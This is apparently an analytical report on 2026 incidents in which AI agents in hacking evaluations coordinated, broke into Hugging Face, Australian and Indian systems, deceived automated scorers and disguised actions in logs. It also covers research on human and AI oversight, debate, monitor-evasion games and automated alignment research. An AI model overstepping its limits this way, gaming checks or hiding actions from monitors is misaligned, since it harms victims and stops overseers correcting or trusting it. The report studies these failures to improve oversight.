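OpenAI took longer to stop everything. It blocked the evaluation on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that all work with the family of models mainly responsible had been shut down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version it had overlooked.

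### How long the delay was

OpenAI recognised its agents' part in the attack on 20 July. The delay before that depends on where one starts counting:

| Event in 2026 | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|
| First stray file, 20 April | 91 |
| First message to other agents, 12 May | 69 |
| Internal team's observation, around 26 May | 55 |
| Alert and decision to let the run continue, 27 June | 23 |
| Investigation of the outage, 5 July | 15 |
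| First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | 9 |

OpenAI took nine days to recognise a break-in that had already happened. The 55 days are more relevant to whether people can guide AI, because for most of that time people could still have prevented the break-in. If the problem to correct was the agents' habit of working together and going online without permission, the response took at least 78 days, from the first message on 12 May to the last shutdown on 29 July.

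Most of the time went to understanding what the agents had done, as in the stock-market crash of 2010. When the responders realized on 19 July that something was badly wrong, they started shutting down the runs that afternoon. They had known about the message board in June but had not seen it as a reason to stop the runs.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from evaluations launched from 7 July onwards. OpenAI had just interrupted its hacking evaluations because of the outage, but it restarted them before anybody in charge understood the message board. That decision probably did more harm than letting the run continue on 27 June, though the restart gets only one sentence in OpenAI's report.

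### Signals missed, misread and left without action

OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these evaluations, so the agents could discuss an attack at length without setting off an alarm. After they returned to the internet on 8 July, the timeline shows no alert until 19 July.

People misread other signals. On 5 July staff investigated a compromised server and repaired it, which was reasonable if the server was the problem. In May the internal team had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access that made the July attack possible, but the leaders who later handled the outage didn't have that information.

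On 27 June, a tool raised the alarm and responders found the cause within the company, but someone who could have recommended a stop failed to do so. Faster detection would not have helped, since the alert came within a day of the agents taking over the server.

OpenAI claims that its later monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The page would have come by early on 10 July, about nine days before the real alert, but it would have helped only if the person paged had made a different decision from the one made in June.

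OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled them. It is writing rules on which behaviours staff must report upwards, who must be involved and who may pause or end an activity. The behaviours to be reported include unauthorised coordination between agents.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

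OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

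Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 exercises have never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the board. Within hours the agents worked out the secret text they were supposed to capture. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for information about how the scorer worked.

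The agents broke into a company to get past a check that, as the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never implemented.

OpenAI explains the attack more simply, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two explanations overlap, but the remedies would differ. Hiding the answers better would deal with theft, but agents that want to study the scorer would still have a reason to break in. When the investigators published on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had recognised its part in the attack, people who had studied the records still disagreed about the main purpose.

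The records were also less reliable than usual. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. All the cases they saw were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the investigators cannot rule out that they missed some cases, since better disguises would be harder to find.

### Limits on the outside investigation

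The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, ending on 16 August. They first worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records chosen more broadly, some of which they already had, and the investigators revised their findings considerably. They could not run the main model or fetch data from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they relied heavily on an AI model to read the records.

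OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing the worry, but investigators who need a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism of that company.

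The agreed scope is a bigger obstacle to learning why discovery took so long. It consisted of seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether the exercises contributed. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the observation in May. The decision of 27 June falls within that period, but none of the questions cover it. The figures of 55 and 23 days therefore come only from OpenAI's account.

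For some weeks, the public had even less information. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI was under significant pressure to give its account of events. By then, the company had published a blog post on 21 July and a seven-point update, which appeared alongside Hugging Face's 23-page report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's June progress report (2026) rates the incidents on two scales. *Overreach* measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits, and *deceptiveness* measures what it did to avoid detection or hide the evidence.

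METR's risk report, published in May, found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. About two months later, agents given impossible tasks attacked Hugging Face. The report was a very good general forecast, but nobody at OpenAI could have used it to identify which run to stop.

### Anthropic's search of old records

Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking evaluations. It found suspicious runs and stopped all such evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had identified the first three break-ins. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

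The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for between 84 and 113 days, depending on the day in April. Finding it took two days. The delay occurred because nobody had looked, not because data was missing or the analysis was difficult.

The signs were sometimes clear. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. A monitor that read this reasoning would have had a fair chance of catching the attacks in April.

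Anthropic reports that neither of the two victim organisations it had reached had noticed anything, and that it was still trying to contact the third.

The quickest correction in any of these cases was automatic. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems, and Claude had used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

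The UK's AI Security Institute avoided this problem in its exercises with Astra by simulating the outside world as well, so nobody had to repair anything after the model's attacks. Companies can't simulate everything an agent might touch, but there is a strong case for trying in hacking tests.

### Australia and India

In September OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites, according to *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. One was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an agent got past the portal's controls and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that its agents had accessed anyone's medical or criminal records, though they had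 written files inside the Medicare system.

On 15 October India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed similar cases. Several AI companies had told it that their agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing and read business records, including personal data. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the organisations had detected this themselves. CERT-In did not name the companies or the victims.

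| Case | Start | First signal | Recognition | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 12 May (messages), 11 July (break-in) | Around 26 May | 20 July | 13 July at Hugging Face, 19–29 July at OpenAI | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April (earliest) | 23 July | 23–24 July | 23 July | 27 July to victims, 30 July to the public |
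| OpenAI and Australian government sites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| Several companies and Indian organisations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 15 October |

The gaps in the table are typical. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a list kept by the AI security company Manifold Security. The list covers 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 percent gave the exact model and version.

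Those 70 days include both the time companies needed to find out and the time they then took to publish. The delay also depends on the starting point, since OpenAI's disclosure came 70 days after the first message on the server but only ten days after the break-in at Hugging Face. A list of publicly reported incidents leaves out those nobody has found or admitted, so the typical delay for all incidents may well be longer.

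### Containment and its limits

There is a good case that people guided the outcome. Hugging Face expelled the agents before it knew whose they were, much as the Chicago exchange had halted a cascade of sales before anybody could explain it. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped the relevant evaluations within hours of realizing something was wrong. Both tightened their monitoring, and OpenAI later paused some training.

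The companies' disclosures also helped others. Hugging Face's announcement prompted OpenAI to get in touch, although at first for the wrong reason, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Without OpenAI's announcement, the April incidents might still be undiscovered. Sharing information quickly is perhaps the easiest way to reduce response time, at least when someone else's system has a similar fault.

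But containment at Hugging Face was partly luck. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The agents had also found little that helped them fool the scorer, so the attack was already slowing down a day before Hugging Face cut off their access.

Some of the harm was also permanent, because a company can replace a stolen password but can't undo the exposure of a private file. In this sense people understood all the incidents in the table too late, even though they acted in time to prevent worse harm. Apart from Hugging Face, the victims whose experience is on record learned of the intrusions from the companies whose agents had carried them out. Victims find out this way only if those companies look for such cases and choose to report them.

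The agents in these tests were trying to score points, which limited what they did with their access. Criminals who direct agents have no such limit. CERT-In says the time to impact in criminal campaigns against Indian firms has fallen from a few days to a few hours. It adds that attackers came back on a larger scale when victims had made only partial repairs, which is similar to what happened to OpenAI in July.

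In September the security firm GreyNoise described a campaign that used AI to attack a brand of print-management software. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that the campaign reached at least 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker had control of the network seven minutes after getting in. Speed alone did not decide the result, since the attacker never gained that control at most of the victims, and an ordinary firewall blocked an attempt elsewhere.

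The most extreme figures come from David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency who was helping an unnamed company recover from an attack. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) reports that he said on CNN that agents had stolen data and encrypted the company's entire file system within 14 minutes, and that staff noticed about four and a half hours later because of an outage. Nobody has independently verified his account. If it is accurate, the company took at least 19 times as long to notice the attack as the agents took to carry it out.

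## Whether reviewers can keep up, with and without help from AI

The on-call staff who let OpenAI's agents carry on in June 2026 had received an alert but misjudged it. As agents do more, people have more to judge, and developers increasingly use other AI models to help them judge it.

### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hospital tool that checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who reviews the tool's results needs to see the scan as well as the tool's probability score. She needs time to examine the scan and the skill to recognise a bleed that the tool has missed. She also needs the authority to overrule the tool and a reason to disagree with it. She may lack that reason if the hospital rewards her only for the number of scans she gets through. If any of these is missing, she can still sign the form, but her review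 won't protect patients.

Some reviewers can oversee an AI tool without seeing every case. In the framework that Gaube and colleagues propose, the radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, a developer watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy, and a compliance officer can order retraining. The developer and the compliance officer work with totals over days or weeks, so a larger number of scans adds much less to their work than to the radiologist's. But they mostly prevent harm to later patients, so the patient whose scan is being read still depends on the radiologist.

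*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. An "approve" button alone doesn't show how well review works. The paper recommends measuring how many problems reviewers detect, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort they need and whether the system recovers.

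### Automation bias and lost practice

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call *automation bias*. It makes a second pair of eyes worth less than it seems. Suppose the tool misses 10 percent of bleeds, and a radiologist working alone would also miss 10 percent. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 percent. If she simply trusts the tool's all-clear half the time, the two of them together miss

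10% × (50% + 50% × 10%) = 5.5%.

The hospital still has two checks on paper, but more than five times as many bleeds get past them.

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem. Operators keep their skill by doing the work. Once a machine does the ordinary part, they lose practice and stop following the situation closely, yet they are still expected to take over when something unusual happens. As the machine improves, they become less prepared for the cases it can't handle. Hospitals are beginning to find out whether this also happens to doctors.

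In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies and argued from research on human reviewers that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He added that the policies therefore do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start.

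Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's argument, and they warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They differ from him mainly in how much they expect from better design. Green's case is strongest for tools such as risk scores, where an official seldom learns whether a particular score was wrong, and weaker for software, where a reviewer can run a test and see the program fail.

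The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. OpenAI's on-call staff could end up in that position over their advice in June, since the company only later began to write rules for such decisions.

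### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask their users for permission before they run a command or change a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this wears reviewers out, a position it summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer." While doing her own work, the user must also judge each request as an expert would, remember the agent's plan and foresee what might go wrong. After enough requests, she stops reading them closely. The paper calls this approval fatigue.

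They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often train models on users' reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts her approval as success, training will favour plans that are easy to skim. The next tired user would then be even less likely to notice a mistake. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

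Mitchell and colleagues don't report how often users approve agents' requests, and an approval rate would be hard to interpret. If one request in 50 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent of them, while someone who clicks without looking approves 100 percent. A better test is to plant known mistakes in an agent's requests and count how many a reviewer catches. If she catches 12 of 20, her measured rate is 60 percent, but with so few mistakes the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent.

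Planted errors are one part of the remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose, which they call cognitive scaffolding. It divides the work between the developers who build agents and the organisations that use them. For instance, developers could:

- make the user write down her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation
- set in advance what the agent may do alone, so that it asks only when a decision really needs a person
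- group related actions so that the user can review a finished piece of work at once
- ask at risky moments what assumption her approval rests on

The organisations would give reviewers breaks and rotate them between tasks. They would have people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which addresses Bainbridge's point about practice. They would also stop people from approving outputs when they gain from the approval, and drop targets that reward volume.

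Most of these ideas come from earlier research on people and machines, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested all of them together on agents. They admit that users may dislike tools that make them think harder, and that tracking reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. Friction also takes time, and companies buy agents to save time, so a company that adopted all of these ideas might have good oversight but little reason to use the agent.

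Reducing the number of decisions reviewers must make is probably the most practical way to help them keep up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. Reducing approvals for these agents needs care, because a clean record, like a clean test before release, may include none of the rare situations in which an agent would go wrong.

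### 802 developers at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers at a mid-sized software company did when the volume of work rose. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output by merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the product. The study covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

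Developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than the rest, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer began using AI, rather than comparing users with non-users. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. The averages below come from the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

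| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer therefore rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI did not cause all of that increase. The main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The cause matters less for reviewers, who had to deal with all the added work.

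The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle. The requests were also larger, so if the median size is a fair guide, the amount of code per reviewer grew by a factor of about 3.5.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and they approved the remaining requests without comment or left them to AI. The share of requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent. Because the total number of requests had also tripled, about nine times as many went without human review as before.

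He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which is slightly generous, because the share of requests that failed to merge rose from 9 to 15 percent. The share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

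These rates can rule out some bad outcomes. If careless review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, developers would have had to undo much of it, and the share of reverts would have risen. But a merge only shows that a request passed review, and the company had changed its review process by letting AI review and sometimes approve requests. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to one change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The share of reverts therefore doesn't reflect security holes that nobody has found, or code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years.

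Bug-fixing pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old faults, or they may have been repairing new ones. He and colleagues had no records from which to determine which explanation was right.

They also warn that this company was an unusually favourable setting for AI, with generous budgets and many new projects. Its experience shows that an organisation can meet its output target while people review much less of the output, and that tracking the target alone would not reveal the drop in review.

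### Debate with human judges

If people can't review everything, AI might help them judge what they do review. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways that weaker overseers, often helped by AI, can supervise more capable systems.

In the simplest arrangement, *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer that may be wrong, and a less capable judge questions the model and decides whether to accept the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people are in much the same position as the judge when they ask a chatbot for an answer and decide whether to accept it. In an earlier experiment it cites, human judges made many of their errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

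In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed an alternative called *debate*, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the more convincing one. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who could not have found the answer alone could still see which side had run out of good replies.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on 507 people in five experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. The basic experiment went like this:

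1. The judge chose the statement that seemed correct and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. About half the judges held the right general belief about the topic at this stage.
2. The judge read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each statement. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.
3. The judge chose again.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. These percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If debate had no effect, a change this large would occur by chance in about 3 percent of such experiments. A separate group had a single copy of Claude as an adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement. That group's accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

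The result is encouraging but modest. The judges ended less than eight points above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. They had also started well below chance, so there were more errors for the debate to correct. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant. Combining several judges' votes according to their confidence worked better and reached 65.3 percent.

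When AI models were the judges, the results were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall could be chance. People can't judge a debate over each of the millions of decisions that agents make, so a company that wants to use debate at that scale will need AI judges, the group that debate helped least reliably.

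### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how oversight depends on the gap in ability between the two sides. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model gets one rating for its skill as a Guard and another for its skill as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. The chance that the Guard wins is

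1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *H* is the Houdini's rating and *G* the Guard's. If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24 percent of games against a Houdini rated 200 points higher, and 9 percent against one rated 400 points higher.

Engels and colleagues assume that as a model's general ability increases, its skill at a game stays flat until it can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once there is nothing left to learn. For example, a model that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't get better at it by becoming more intelligent. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

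Researchers had AI models play four games against one another. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini (the AI being overseen) had a general rating 400 points above that of the first Guard (the first overseer).

| Game | The Guard's task | As models became more capable | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
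| Debate | A judge must pick the side that is telling the truth | Judges improved, debaters hardly changed | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | An auditor must spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both sides improved, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Guards improved, Houdinis hardly changed | 9.4% |

At this gap, Debate's success rate is far higher than the other games', but it is less than two percentage points above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. In the other three games, a Guard that played at random would almost never win, so success rates around 10 percent reflect some skill, though they are still far too low to rely on.

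The direction of the trends is more informative than the percentages. Where skill as a Guard rises faster than skill as a Houdini, overseers can hope to keep up as both improve. Backdoor code is the worrying game because extra ability helped attackers more than overseers. The stronger attackers did better because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they disguised it better.

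Engels and colleagues told the models to play these roles, and an AI narrator decided whether the wargame's AI had escaped. A real system could be harder to catch if it had years to learn its overseers' habits, but those overseers would also have tools that these Guards lacked. The success rates are therefore best treated as a worked example of the method.

### Chains of overseers

The percentages in the table are already based on developers using the best possible chain. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, people trust the stronger model and use it to oversee a still stronger one, and so on. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, because the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed.

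Whether this helps depends mostly on who has the advantage when both sides are equally capable. Suppose for simplicity that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. Let *A* be the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and let the final system be *D* points more capable than the first Guard. In a chain of *n* equal steps, the chance of success is then

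[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]^*n*.

| Steps in the chain | No advantage for the Guard, final system 400 points stronger | Guard's advantage 800 points, final system 800 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | 88% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 85% |

When a task favours the overseer, a chain of overseers can raise the chance of successful oversight from about even to fairly high, although the chance falls again if the chain is too long. Otherwise, each extra step adds another chance to fail. Developers would therefore gain more from making the task easier to oversee, for instance by restricting what the system can do, than from adding overseers.

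The formula also assumes that a model that passes inspection can be trusted to inspect the next one. If a model passes by deceiving its overseer, every later inspection in the chain depends on that deceptive model.

Engels and colleagues show how the risk accumulates when developers have to repeat the exercise for every generation of models. If each generation carries a 10 percent risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls below 50 percent after about six and a half generations. That takes 26 months if a new generation arrives every four months, or six and a half years if one arrives every year.

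Later work mostly refines this picture. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that debate may not help an AI judge, which each link of a chain would need. They also reviewed other studies and report that debate helps only if the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. In one study they reviewed, debate in training reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, but in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

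*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies using debate to produce such training rewards. It repeats Engels and colleagues' finding that debate did best of the four games and that success in all of them declines as the overseen system gets stronger.

The weakest judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge checks the consensus. With the weakest judge, this method beat debate by 6.3 percent on average, but with two stronger judges it did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The comparison used only one pair of advising models. The method can also hide errors, because two models that share a mistake will agree on it and the judge will see no disagreement to investigate.

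### AI researchers that repair AI models

AI can also take over the work itself and leave people to check the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information, and had the agents look for training methods that would reduce them in small open models.

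Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method and write a short paper on it before seeing any result. A monitor then checked the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

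For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas on seven of the ten faults. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

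Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing its score, while the agents could revise theirs many times. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it was probably partly luck. People might do much better in a fair contest that let them run experiments too.

Another part of the study had a fairer design. Agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. These agents apparently did not need an experienced person to tell them where to start on faults that benchmarks already measure.

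Chen and colleagues also tested one step in a chain of overseers. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. This raised the Opus model's score on a behavioural audit to 65 percent, close to the released version's 72 percent. The two models were only two points apart on a capability index, at 156 and 158, so the result provides little evidence about overseeing a much stronger system.

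People have trouble keeping up with research even when agents do it. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and a person who spent half an hour reading the short paper on each would need about 20 working weeks. Chen and colleagues therefore left the checking to AI as well. After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by luck. Other agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved their code.

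None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. But the agents, the monitor that approved the code and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 can't recognise some kinds of its own cheating, both checks would miss them and the 2.4 percent figure would leave them out.

The word "well-characterized" in the title is also an important limit. Each of these faults already had a benchmark, so the agents could measure their progress automatically. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in its release process when it updated GPT-4o in 2025. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is vaguer than this and hard to check. In such research, automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People could then wrongly believe that the next model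 was safe, even if no agent was working against its makers.

### Whether people can trust the helper

In the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues had far more records and messages than three people could read in the time available. They write that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although Sol was also one of the models that had run the hacking exercises. They could not rule out that it had misled them, intentionally or not. A model that treats an action as normal while working on a task may also treat it as normal when reading the records, and so leave it out of a summary.

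Some errors in the analysis are known. The AI classifier that sorted the agents' messages was particularly bad at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with records, so Wijk and colleagues merged the two categories. They also thought at first that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated hundreds of others.

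AI nevertheless let the investigators cover more of the records than anyone could have a few years earlier. Without it, three people would have read a few dozen records in six days and guessed at the rest. Reviewers now need a practical way to check an AI's reading without repeating all of it.

People can check the AI's account by reading a random sample of the records themselves. If they compare 100 records with the account and find no serious error, they can be 95 percent confident that it is seriously wrong about fewer than 3 percent of all the records. The sample has to be random because, if the AI chooses the records, people test its account only on those it has already understood.

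Investigators can also plant cases whose answers they already know, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for human reviewers. They could add a few records containing a hidden unauthorised action and see whether the AI reports it. This would measure how often the AI misses something, which investigators can't learn from its summary alone.

Evidence from outside the agents' reach is better still, because the agents had disguised some of their actions in the records and even a perfect reader could be misled. Investigators can compare the agents' version of events with logs from the computers of the victim, Hugging Face. However, those logs cover only what happened on Hugging Face's side, and the agents had also attacked OpenAI's systems.

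Finally, a model from another company could read the same records. If each reader misses 20 percent of the serious cases and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4 percent. This would require OpenAI to show a competitor's model its agents' private reasoning, and it may well refuse. The investigators could instead run an open model on OpenAI's own computers.

Comparing two readers' lists also gives an estimate of how many cases both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose the first reader finds 60 serious cases, the second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second reader has found two thirds of the first reader's cases, so its 50 cases are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be about 75. The two lists together contain 70 cases, so about five are still missing. If both models learned from similar data and miss the same things,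 their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low.

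## Social effects that appear only after wide use

An investigator could read every record of an AI system's work and still miss some of its effects. Suppose a manager uses a chatbot to write the summaries that a trainee used to write. The conversation is harmless and the chatbot has made no mistake, but if thousands of managers do the same and then hire fewer trainees, many young people will struggle to start a career. No test before release could show this, because it depends on how many managers later cut their hiring.

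The social effects of widely used AI build up slowly, and people can recognise them only by comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it from people similar to those affected who had less exposure to AI.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose that 10 percent of people are severely lonely and that heavy use of a chatbot would raise this to 11 percent. A researcher compares *n* heavy users with *n* similar people who don't use it. Even if the chatbot had no effect, chance would make the two percentages differ, typically by about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the usual rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference *d* at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researcher needs *d* to be about 2.8 times as large as that. Solving for *n* gives

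*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

With *p* at 10 percent and *d* at one percentage point, the study needs about 14,400 people in each group.

| Rise from 10% to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 15% | 576 |
| 12% | 3,600 |
| 11% | 14,400 |
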